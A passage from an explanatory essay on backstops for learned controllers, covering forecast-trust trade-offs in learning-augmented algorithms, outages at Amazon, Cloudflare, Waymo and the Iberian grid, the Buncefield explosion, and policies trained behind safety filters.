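Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) prove in the full version of the 2018 paper that the extra cost is at most the forecast's error in minutes. In the first example, the error is 995 minutes and the extra cost is 990. Trusting the forecast completely is therefore reasonable while its errors stay small, but an operator can't count on small errors under distribution shift.

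### A rule with adjustable trust

The compromise that Purohit and colleagues proposed has a *trust parameter*, λ, between 0 and 1. A smaller λ means more trust. The operator switches the server off

- after λ × b minutes if the forecast is at least b;
- after b ÷ λ minutes if the forecast is shorter.

With λ = 0.5, the server waits 5 minutes after a long forecast and 20 after a short one.

Suppose first that the forecast is right. If it predicts a long idle period, the total cost is λb for running the server plus b for restarting it, or (1 + λ) × b, compared with a best possible cost of b. If it predicts a short one, work arrives while the server is still on, so the cost is the lowest possible. The cost is therefore at most 1 + λ times the best possible, a bound researchers call the rule's *consistency*.

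If a long forecast is wrong, the worst case is that work arrives just after the switch-off. The cost is then λb + b and the best possible was λb, so the ratio is 1 + 1/λ. If a short forecast is wrong, the worst case is an idle period longer than b/λ. The cost is then b/λ + b and the best possible was b, so the ratio is again 1 + 1/λ. The rule's *robustness* is this limit on the ratio, which holds however wrong the forecast is.

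The table shows the costs with λ = 0.5.

| Forecast | Actual idle period | Rule with forecast | 10-minute rule | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 60 minutes | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Long | Just over 5 minutes | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Short | 5 minutes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Short | 60 minutes | 30 | 20 | 10 |

With the forecast, the cost can reach three times the best possible, compared with twice for the plain 10-minute rule. The operator accepts this weaker guarantee for the saving in the first row. Trusting the forecast more increases both the potential saving and the worst-case cost. With λ = 0.1, the cost is at most 1.1 times the best possible when the forecast is right, but it can be 11 times when the forecast is wrong.

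The exchange is worthwhile only if the forecast is right often enough. A correct long forecast saves 5, and the worst mistake after a long forecast adds 10. If every mistake were that bad, long forecasts would have to be right more than two thirds of the time to reduce the average cost. Some mistakes are harmless, because the server is still on if work arrives within the first five minutes.

### Why the trade-off is unavoidable

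Wei and Zhang (2020) prove in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) can improve on these two limits together. They credit two earlier papers with the same result.

Suppose the forecast is for an hour without work, and the operator wants to pay at most 15 if it is right. The server must then switch off within 5 minutes, because the restart alone costs 10. But if work arrives just after a switch-off at 5 minutes, the operator has paid 15, three times the 5 that would have been enough. Switching off earlier makes this ratio worse. Guaranteeing at most 1.5 times the minimum cost when the forecast is right therefore means accepting a worst case of at least 3 times the minimum.

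An operator can also set a worst-case limit first and use the forecast only within it. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), a switch-off time keeps the cost within r times the best possible exactly when it lies between b ÷ (r − 1) and b × (r − 1). If b is 10 minutes, r = 2 allows only a switch-off time of 10 minutes. With r = 3, the operator can use the forecast to choose any time from 5 to 20 minutes. The larger-of-two rule in production autoscalers similarly restricts the forecast, but it sets only a lower limit.

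Choosing the switch-off time at random improves the trade-off, because no single idle period is then the worst case for every choice. Without a forecast, the best random rule costs on average at most about 1.58 times the best possible. With a forecast, if the worst case is capped at 3 times the best possible, random choice lowers the limit for a correct forecast from 1.5 to about 1.22, provided the restart cost is large compared with that of one time step. Wei and Zhang prove that no rule can improve on this trade-off. The limits for random rules apply to the average cost, so a single unlucky choice can cost more.

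The price of using predictions varies between problems. The 2018 paper also considered a machine that has to finish several jobs of unknown length with the smallest total of completion times, and can pause one job to work on another. *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions* (2026) establishes the exact trade-off there for deterministic rules. If the result must be within a small fraction ε of the best possible when the predictions are right, the lowest achievable worst case is about

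1/√ε + 1/6

For ε = 0.01, that is about 10 times the best possible. For the idle server, the corresponding figure is 101.

### Using more of the forecast

The 2018 rule uses only whether the forecast is above or below b. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) shows that this wastes information. After a short forecast, waiting 10 minutes and waiting 20 are both optimal if the forecast is right, but waiting 20 has a worst-case ratio of 3 instead of 2.

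Their rule also responds differently to forecasts slightly above b. With λ = 0.5, it keeps the server on until just after the predicted end if the forecast is between 10 and about 15 minutes. The table gives the cost divided by the best possible cost.

| Forecast | 2018 rule: if right | 2018 rule: worst case | 2025 rule: if right | 2025 rule: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
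| 12 minutes | 1.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 60 minutes | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

The worst case is still 3 for long forecasts, as Wei and Zhang proved it must be. But an operator whose forecasts are mostly short now gives up almost none of the guarantee.

The rule in the middle row can do badly when work arrives just after the forecast time. If the forecast is 12 minutes and work arrives six seconds late, the 2025 rule has just switched the server off and the cost is 22, compared with 15 under the 2018 rule. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) warns that a rule can have the best possible pair of limits and still perform badly when the forecast is slightly wrong. Waiting until 13 minutes would cover errors of up to a minute and raise the worst case only to 2.3. Li and colleagues add a similar tolerance to their rule for a different problem, choosing when to sell at a changing price.

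They also tested a randomized version on a device with four power states, using gaps between storage requests recorded on a smartphone. It used less energy than the earlier randomized rule and the best rule without forecasts. Trusting the forecasts completely used even less energy, but only when they were very accurate. These forecasts were the true gap lengths plus random noise, so the test doesn't show how the rule handles forecasts that are always wrong in the same direction, as can happen after a distribution shift.

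### Learning how much to trust

A server has many idle periods, so the operator can adjust the trust parameter from experience. Antoniadis and colleagues describe a method that tracks what several levels of trust would have cost so far and favours those with lower costs. Its average total cost is close to the best possible if the forecasts are right, and never much more than 1.58 times the best possible if they are wrong, apart from a fixed extra amount.

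This is consistent with Wei and Zhang's result, because their proof concerns a single idle period and allows no fixed extra amount. An allowance of 10 hardly matters over thousands of periods, but it would make the guarantee meaningless for one period, since switching off at once always stays within that allowance.

However, the limit applies to the total cost, so it permits an expensive week after a year of accurate forecasts. Antoniadis and colleagues point to other learning methods that compete with a strategy that changes its level of trust in the forecasts several times. These methods suit a forecaster that is reliable only in some periods, though each change adds to the permitted cost.

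Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, applies the same idea to model predictive control. The controller plans with a mixture of the forecast and a safe default value:

λ × forecast + (1 − λ) × default

Here a larger λ means more trust, the reverse of the idle-server rule. If the default is zero, λ works like Skogestad's "chicken factor", except that the controller keeps adjusting it as the forecast errors become known. Li proves that the cost approaches the best possible as forecasts improve and stays within a limit when they are bad. The proof assumes that every disturbance lies within a set the designer specified and that a safe action exists for all of them. It does not cover disturbances outside that set, which are a severe form of distribution shift.

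### Adding servers when load rises

Adding servers is harder than switching one off, because work can pile up before they are added. In *Online Capacity Scaling Augmented With Unreliable Machine Learning Predictions*, Rutten and Mukherjee (2021) count the costs of waiting work, power and activating servers. Their rule for operating without forecasts activates servers faster as the queue grows, and its total cost is at most five times the lowest possible.

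The forecast-based method uses a fixed confidence setting, r, instead of learning it from past accuracy, because past accuracy doesn't guarantee future accuracy. At r = 10, the cost is about 10% above the best possible when the forecast is exact, ignoring smaller terms in the formula. When the forecast is wrong, the cost is guaranteed only to stay within 16√2 × r^3.5 times the best possible, which is about 71,600 times at r = 10.

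A limit that high is of little practical use, although the rule may do far better than has been proven. Rutten and Mukherjee also prove that any algorithm within a fraction δ of the best possible when forecasts are right has a worst case of at least 1/(4δ). For δ = 10%, that minimum is only 2.5, far below the limit they can guarantee.

Both of their guarantees assume that servers start almost instantly. They defend this by noting that an "inactive" server is often doing low-priority work that the operator can stop quickly. If starting takes a time t, they prove that for some power prices every deterministic rule has a worst case of at least

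ω × t² ÷ (2 × β)

where ω is the cost per minute of each unit of waiting work and β is the cost of activating a server. With ω = 10, β = 10 and the picture website's 4-minute lag, this is 8. Doubling the lag raises it to 32. As waiting becomes more expensive, the ratio grows without limit, so no single guarantee covers every service. Forecasts are most valuable when the lag is long, but that is also when a backstop can promise least if they are wrong.

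### Known costs and a working timer

The idle-server limits also hold only if the operator knows the cost of a restart. Suppose the operator believes it is 10, but slow replies during the restart lose customers and the true cost is 40. The 10-minute rule can then cost 50 when 10 would have been enough, a ratio of 5 instead of 2. The 2018 rule with λ = 0.5 can cost 45 when 5 would have been enough, a ratio of 9 instead of 3. Trusting the forecast more therefore also makes a wrong cost estimate more harmful.

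Every limit on the idle server's cost depends on the server switching off when it should. When the forecast predicts a short idle period, only the timer stops the cost from growing. If the timer program has crashed or the server doesn't respond to the command, the server stays on until work arrives, and the operator is no better protected than if they had trusted the forecast completely.

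## When does the backstop itself fail?

A backstop can fail by doing nothing, as when the idle server's timer crashes, or by acting and making matters worse. Amazon, Cloudflare, Waymo and the Spanish electricity grid have each had a serious failure in which a protective mechanism spread the damage or stopped the system. Only Cloudflare's and Waymo's systems included a learned component, but a learned controller's backstop could fail in any of these four ways.

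### Code that rarely runs

Around 2001, Amazon's retail website began showing how quickly each product could ship. The information was in a supply-chain database that couldn't answer a query for every product on every page. Engineers therefore gave each web server a *cache*, a separate program that kept copies of the answers. They also wrote a fallback that made a server query the database directly if its cache failed.

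Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at AWS, describes how the fallback worked for months until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up. No pages loaded, because all the web server processes were waiting for the database. Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide needed the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have kept customers from seeing shipping speeds.

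A test could easily miss this, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 web servers each look up 200 shipping speeds a second. The caches answer 99% of these lookups, and the database can handle 1,000 queries a second.

| Caches that have failed | Queries reaching the database each second |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 398 |
| 4 | 992 |
| 5 | 1,190 |
| 100 | 20,000 |

The fallback fails only when five or more caches are down together, so stopping one cache to test it won't reveal the failure.

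Gabrielson says that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks for critical failures in distributed systems, which run across many machines. Engineers can't easily reproduce the conditions that trigger a fallback, so a bug in its code can remain for years, and by then the people who wrote the code may have forgotten how it works. A fallback also changes the system's behaviour when other things are already going wrong.

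He adds that the 2001 design was illogical, because the website didn't need the cache if the database could handle direct queries, and the fallback was dangerous if it couldn't. This is too strict, because the database could safely handle direct queries from a few servers but not from all of them. A fallback capped at, say, 500 direct queries a second across all servers would have helped in a small failure and done little harm in a large one. A circuit breaker in front of the database could also have let pages load without shipping speeds.

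Gabrielson recommends alternatives such as putting the effort into making the main method more reliable, returning an error and letting the calling program try again, or sending data before anyone needs it. AWS, for example, sends security credentials in advance to programs on its servers. The credentials stay valid for many hours, so the programs keep working if the distribution system breaks down for a while.

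Gabrielson's last alternative is to keep the fallback but use it all the time. The service runs both methods continuously and picks between their answers at random, so engineers soon discover if either has broken. He calls this *failover* rather than fallback, but it is also a good reply to his own argument, since many backstops are already in regular use. The reactive rule in a production autoscaler calculates a server count at short intervals and often sets the capacity, so its code doesn't sit unused for months.

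Using a backstop constantly tests it only at the scale of that use. In the invented example, sending 1% of cached lookups directly to the database would bring its load to about 400 queries a second, which wouldn't reveal the problem. Sending half of them would bring the load to about 10,000 and expose the problem on the first day. Gabrielson's condition that a service treat both methods as equally valid is therefore important. Similarly, an autoscaling rule that adds two servers every morning might still fail to add 20.

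Retries can also become a rarely used fallback. A program may repeat failed requests only occasionally for months, and then thousands of copies of it start doing so at once. AWS monitors the overall retry rate and alerts engineers when it rises.

### A limit that stopped the system

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. A machine-learning model gives each request a *bot score*, which customers can use to block automated visitors. A *feature file* lists the traits the model uses to make its predictions. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, because attackers change their tactics quickly. To save time and prevent runaway memory use, the software reserves memory for at most 200 features, and the model used about 60.

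On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, according to the company's account of the outage (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that builds the feature file then began to return duplicate rows, and the file exceeded 200 features. Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling would give only about 120 features, so at least one of these figures must be imprecise.

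Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its *proxy*, the software that handles their traffic, to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. In the new version, the check detected that the file was too large and returned an error, but the surrounding code couldn't handle it, so the program crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, while customers who didn't use them noticed nothing.

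The older proxy's failure was much milder for most websites, so Cloudflare's engineers moved two internal services to it during the outage, which reduced those services' errors. But a wrong score doesn't produce an error message. If the default score had marked every visitor as human, bots could have passed through unnoticed until somebody checked the scores.

The limit detected the bad file, but the software's response caused the damage. A better response would have been to reject the new file, keep the previous one and alert an engineer. The engineers eventually did this by hand, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the failures began. A slightly outdated list of features might have missed some new bots, but that is a minor problem compared with a website going offline.

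The engineers took a long time to find the cause, partly because the network kept recovering. At first, only part of the database cluster had the new permissions, so the file generated every five minutes could be good or bad. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, and the engineers suspected an attack.

Other protective systems made the problem worse. Cloudflare's software automatically attaches debugging information to unexpected errors, and there were so many errors that this used enough processor time to slow traffic. After engineers restored the file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the customer dashboard.

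Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input, add more switches for turning off a feature everywhere, and stop error reports from using up resources. It also planned to review how each part of the proxy handles errors. Another precaution is to release changes gradually. In AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems*, Joe Magerramov describes limits on how fast a tool can change servers, so that a mistake affects only a small share of them at first. Trying each feature file on a few machines for a minute would probably have revealed the crash, but it would also have delayed the response to new bots by a minute.

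### A queue full of the same question

Waymo's driverless taxis can request human help when their software is uncertain, which is a sensible backstop when only one car needs it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while a sharp rise in confirmation requests created a backlog.

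Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

According to the filing, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or almost two per car. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, fewer than 64, someone had to retrieve it. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

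Magerramov describes a similar problem at home. When his internet connection failed, he switched to his phone's mobile network, which belonged to a different company, but it slowed down because many of his neighbours had switched too. The mobile network could handle customers whose connections failed at different times, but not a whole neighbourhood at once.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car needs help once every 100 minutes on average, and a remote worker takes one minute to handle each request. The fleet then sends 10 requests a minute, which keeps 10 workers busy on average. If the cars need help for unrelated reasons, the number needing it at any moment follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, or about 3.2 here. A fleet with 20 workers would have too few only about 0.16% of the time.

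Now suppose the power fails across the city, and each moving car asks for confirmation every 10 minutes. The fleet sends 100 requests a minute, while the 20 workers can answer only 20. The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting doesn't send another request. It settles when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the workers can answer:

moving cars × 0.1 = 20

That leaves 200 cars moving and 800 waiting. The queue stops growing because four fifths of the fleet has stopped. At 20 answers a minute, each stopped car waits 800 ÷ 20 = 40 minutes.

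This problem can get worse as the fleet grows. A fleet of 10,000 cars would normally need 100 workers at a time, with a standard deviation of 10, so 130 workers would protect it about as well as 20 protected the smaller fleet. Random variation is smaller relative to the average in a large fleet, so the company can manage with 30% spare capacity instead of 100%. In the power cut, however, 130 workers could keep only 1,300 cars moving, leaving 87% of the fleet waiting instead of 80%.

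These figures are invented, because Waymo's accounts don't give the number of confirmation requests or how long each took. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, the company employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the United States, or one for every 43 cars. That may be enough when requests are unrelated. Some of the stopped taxis were also blocking others, so remote workers might have needed to release them in a particular order, according to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

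At a hearing described by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests also slowed answers on a second backstop, the hotline that emergency workers can call when a Waymo car is in their way. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that one worker was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

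The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car, while the city had documented at least four. The city acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut.

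In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, calls the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The distinction is useful because most cars handled most dark signals correctly. But software also determined how often a car asked for help and where it waited, so hiring more people wasn't the only remedy.

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so the cars there have more context and need less confirmation. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can act sooner. In the invented fleet, cutting requests to one per car every 50 minutes would bring the total down to 20 a minute, just within the workers' capacity.

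But both changes apply only to dark signals, and an earthquake or a flood could leave the whole fleet uncertain about something else. With the power-cut setting, cars also make more decisions without a human check in conditions that used to prompt one. Whether that is safe depends on how many of those checks had prevented a mistake, which Waymo hasn't reported.

Magerramov recommends *jitter*, small random differences in when machines act, to prevent sudden peaks in demand. Twenty workers could handle one question from each of 1,000 cars if the questions were spread over 50 minutes. But in a power cut lasting hours, each car has new questions at every dark signal, and spreading them out doesn't reduce the total.

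### Trips that raised the voltage

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity within about a minute and a half. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, describes a cascade in which generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection pushed it higher.

An overvoltage trip disconnects a generator when voltage exceeds a threshold, to protect equipment from damage. This works well for one generator with a local fault, but it could make matters worse across a grid. The reason involves *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current network to maintain electric and magnetic fields. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and power lines absorb more when they carry more current.

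*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains why the loss of one generator raised the voltage for those still connected. Many Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power on the day of the blackout, so when one tripped, the grid lost that absorption. The lines that had carried its output also carried less current and therefore absorbed less reactive power.

Whether such a cascade stops depends on how much each loss causes next. Let g be the generation that trips as a result of each megawatt already lost. If g is below 1, an initial loss of D leads to a total loss of

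D ÷ (1 − g)

With g = 0.5, losing 100 megawatts (MW) leads to further losses of 50, 25 and so on, for a total of 200. With g = 1.2, the next losses are 120 and 144, and after ten rounds the grid has lost about 2,600 MW. The trips are the same in both cases, but the grid can't absorb their effects in the second.

The cascade in Spain accelerated over 24 seconds. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 MW. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and one second after that it lost 928 MW across several provinces. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

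Several conditions made it easier for the loss of one generator to cause the loss of others. Spain allowed its main network to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the 472-page report, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. When the grid ran at its legal limit, generators were therefore at most 5 kilovolts from being allowed to disconnect, and some had no margin. Some generators were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

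The transmission operator also couldn't see the excessive voltages at the shared substations that connect many wind and solar plants to the grid, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025). Bialek notes that the voltage on the main network was still below 435 kilovolts when many of the plants tripped.

Most of the grid's other protection was too slow or didn't respond to voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high. Operators could lower the voltage by connecting *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to do this manually. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. They couldn't connect the rest in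 time.

The last automatic defence was load shedding, which cuts off customers when a shortage of generation lowers the grid's frequency. It worked as its designers intended, but they had prepared for a shortage of power, and on that day the grid's voltage was also too high. Disconnecting customers tended to raise the voltage further, because their equipment stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines supplying them carried less current.

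ENTSO-E's experts found no single root cause, and the trips were only one factor. Their simulations showed that more reserve capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Earlier that day, operators had reconnected lines and reduced exports to calm swings in the flow of power across Europe. This worked but also raised the voltage. Removing the trips would have exposed equipment to damage. The experts instead recommended a lower operating limit, automatic reactors, correct trip settings, and generators that adjust their reactive power to the voltage.

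### What testing can find

An ordinary software test would have found Cloudflare's fault, because loading a file with 201 features on one machine would have crashed the new proxy immediately. To think of that test, someone only had to consider that Cloudflare's own systems might produce a bad file.

Inspection could also have found the incorrect settings on individual Spanish generators, much as proof tests find faults in a chemical plant's trips. There had already been some warning. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes frequent earlier disconnections due to high voltage as symptoms of a systemic problem. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for that review and had an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's role, but ENTSO-E's experts also recommended investigating every unexpected trip in normal operation.

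Correct settings alone would not have made the grid safe, because the rules left almost no margin between normal operation and a trip. Load shedding is an even clearer example, because it met its requirements on the day of the blackout and so would presumably have passed a test against them. Fixing these problems requires changing the design, and engineers can find them only by simulating the whole grid with all its protection acting together.

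The same applies to Amazon's fallback and Waymo's queue, which both worked in small failures. Waymo says its approach to confirmation had been effective in earlier, smaller power cuts. Amazon could have exposed the flaw by stopping every cache at once, but doing so on the live website would have caused the outage. It is safer to multiply the demand from one machine in trouble by the number of machines that could be in the same trouble at once, and compare the result with the capacity of whatever they all depend on. For the invented website, this gives 200 × 100 = 20,000 queries a second against a capacity of 1,000, and for the invented fleet, 100 requests a minute against a capacity of 20.

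When the shortfall is that large, adding capacity is usually too expensive, so the backstop has to use less of it. For example, a web page can leave out the shipping speed. A car that can't get an answer can pull over where it won't block an ambulance, if it can do so without help.

The calculation still depends on whether somebody thinks of the shared condition in advance. San Francisco has asked the state to require driverless-car companies to write emergency plans and test them in exercises with the city, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. The city had reason to worry about the hotline because dispatchers had called it five times during an emergency in June 2025, six months before the power cut, and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response.

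## When does a backstop hide failures of the learned part?

A backstop can hide the learned part's errors when nobody counts how often the backstop intervenes. In some systems, the learned part comes to depend on the backstop during training and fails badly without it.

### The arithmetic of masking

Suppose the picture website's autoscaler makes 1,000 decisions a day. The forecast is too low in 20 of them, and in 95% of those cases the reactive rule adds the missing servers in time. Then traffic patterns change, and the forecast is too low 200 times a day.

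| Each day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast misses | 20 | 200 |
| Interventions by the reactive rule | 19 | 190 |
| Visible failures | 1 | 10 |
| Decisions with a good result | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Intervention rate | 1.9% | 19% |

An operator who promised good results 99% of the time still barely keeps that promise, even though the forecast now misses one decision in five instead of one in 50. If the reactive rule broke, the site would have 200 failures a day, compared with 20 if it had broken before the forecast got worse.

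Improving the backstop can hide the change completely. If the operator had also shortened the lag so that the rule caught 99.5% of the 200 daily misses, visible failures would have stayed at one a day (200 × 0.005).

The intervention rate shows this kind of decline but not others. When an autoscaler uses the larger of two numbers, a forecast that is too high raises the bill without causing an intervention. A wrong answer that looks normal, such as the zero scores from Cloudflare's older proxy, may count as neither an intervention nor a failure.

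### When one event defeats both

The calculation assumes that the reactive rule is as reliable when the forecast is wrong as at any other time. If the forecast fails in 2% of decisions and the rule in 5%, and the failures are independent, both fail together in

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 0.1% of decisions. That is the one visible failure a day in the table.

If a common cause, such as a meter that reports half the true load, makes both parts fail in 1% of decisions, the joint failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the calculated figure. Coincidences among the remaining failures bring it to about 1.04%. Separate tests of the two parts would still give failure rates of 2% and 5%, so they wouldn't reveal the problem.

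The website would have about 10 visible failures a day, the same number as when the forecast became ten times worse. But the worse forecast raises interventions from 19 to 190, while the shared fault lowers them to about 10 because the rule now catches only half of the 20 misses. A falling intervention rate can therefore mean that the rule is catching a smaller share of the misses.

### The tank at Buncefield

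In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, causing a huge explosion. Britain's safety and environmental regulators, acting jointly as the COMAH Competent Authority, published the official account, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the criminal trials. No learned component was involved, but the case shows in detail how two layers can both stop working without anyone in charge noticing.

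The tank had a gauge that showed the level in the control room and could trigger three alarms. It also had a separate switch, which should have closed the inlet valves if the petrol rose too high. At 3:05 am on 11 December, the gauge stuck. Its reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so none could sound. Petrol kept arriving for another two and a half hours before the tank overflowed. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the lower of the two flow rates in the report, that added about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity.

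The switch did nothing. Engineers tested it by raising a lever to imitate a full tank, then returning the lever to its horizontal working position. If the lever dropped below horizontal, it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in place, but the company that installed the switch thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and didn't fit it. Engineers could therefore confirm that the switch worked and leave it disabled after the test.

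More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded just after six o'clock. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days.

The gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in a contractor, but nobody found the cause. Because staff didn't record every fault, the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck. Each quick repair restored the reading and made the problem look smaller than it was.

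Supervisors had also come to rely on the alarms during ordinary filling. Throughput had risen fourfold since the late 1960s, one screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and staff couldn't see the flow rate in two of the three pipelines. They sometimes let a tank fill past its "high" alarm, and occasionally past the "high-high" alarm above it. An alarm that staff use to decide when to stop filling is no longer a backstop, because nobody is controlling the level before it sounds.

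According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the depot relied more on the switch because the gauge had problems, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the tank's previous switch wasn't working, but they kept using the tank until a new switch arrived in July. The control screen also had an emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors didn't know this.

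The sticking gauge and the missing padlock were separate physical faults, but both involved poor maintenance by the same contractor, and site management didn't track either one. A different sensor would therefore not have been enough to make the layers independent in practice.

A learned forecast can decline in the same way if engineers keep correcting its mistakes by hand without counting them. The decline may be even harder to notice than a stuck gauge, because the forecast keeps changing and looks plausible. A precaution for both is to check one measurement against another. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level reading didn't match the filling data. An autoscaler could similarly compare its request counter with the number of replies its servers have sent.

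### Policies that learn behind a filter

Masking can also affect how a controller learns. A *safety filter* checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action. A common version for robots limits the speed towards an obstacle:

speed ≤ α × h

where h is the distance left before the safety margin and α is a constant. If α is 1 per second and the robot has 2 metres left, it can approach at up to 2 metres a second. Researchers often train robots behind such a filter because real robots can't afford many crashes.

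The filter also removes information the policy needs. Whether the policy proposes 3 metres a second or 30, the robot moves at 2 and earns the reward for moving at 2. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The reward doesn't distinguish a slightly unsafe proposal from a reckless one, or either from a safe one.

A simple remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

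w × (proposed speed − permitted speed)²

With w = 1, proposing 3 metres a second costs 1 point, and proposing 30 costs 784.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how the weight w affects a policy's dependence on the filter. They trained policies to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight, then tested each policy with the filter on and off. The highest possible score was 250.

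| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that scored best with the filter was almost useless without it. An operator who looked only at scores with the filter would have chosen that policy. Raising w to 10 lowered the score with the filter by less than 2%, and removing the filter then caused no drop on average, though scores without the filter varied much more.

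Even then, every policy broke the flight limits once the filter was off. This was partly because the position limits lay 5% inside the figure-of-eight path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend keeping the filter in use, even for policies trained with the penalty.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to produce policies that could work without a backstop. They tested a simulated robot on 1,000 random obstacle courses. A policy trained with a filter as its backstop succeeded on 98.8% of courses with the filter and 38.7% without it. A policy trained and tested without a filter succeeded on 51.4%, so training with the filter made the robot less successful when the filter was removed.

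Adding a penalty for unsafe proposals raised the success rate without the filter to 92.7%. Training with the penalty but no filter gave 91.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. The filter mainly prevented crashes during training, though it also helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement (91.7% against 87.6%).

### From one robot to a team

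The penalty worked much less well for teams. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles, then removed the safety filter. They also tested the policies on 16 robots with two obstacles, without retraining.

| Training behind the filter | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Robots reaching their goal, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
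|---|---|---|---|
| No further measure | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty, as in CBF-RL | 44.0% | 11.4% | Not reported |
| Copying the filter | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Copying the filter, different learning method | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |

In the first row, every robot reached its goal, so a score based only on arrivals would have been perfect. With the penalty, few robots arrived, because it discouraged them from going near anything and every route through a crowd passes near something. Gadipudi and colleagues used the penalty with a different learning algorithm from Yang and colleagues', so this isn't a direct test of the original system.

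The training data had a second gap. A filter that prevents collisions also prevents near-collisions, so the policy never learns how to respond to them. The researchers' own solution was to generate artificial near-collisions, calculate what the filter would do in each, and train the policy to do the same. This eliminated collisions among three robots, but some still occurred among 16, in conditions far from those in training.

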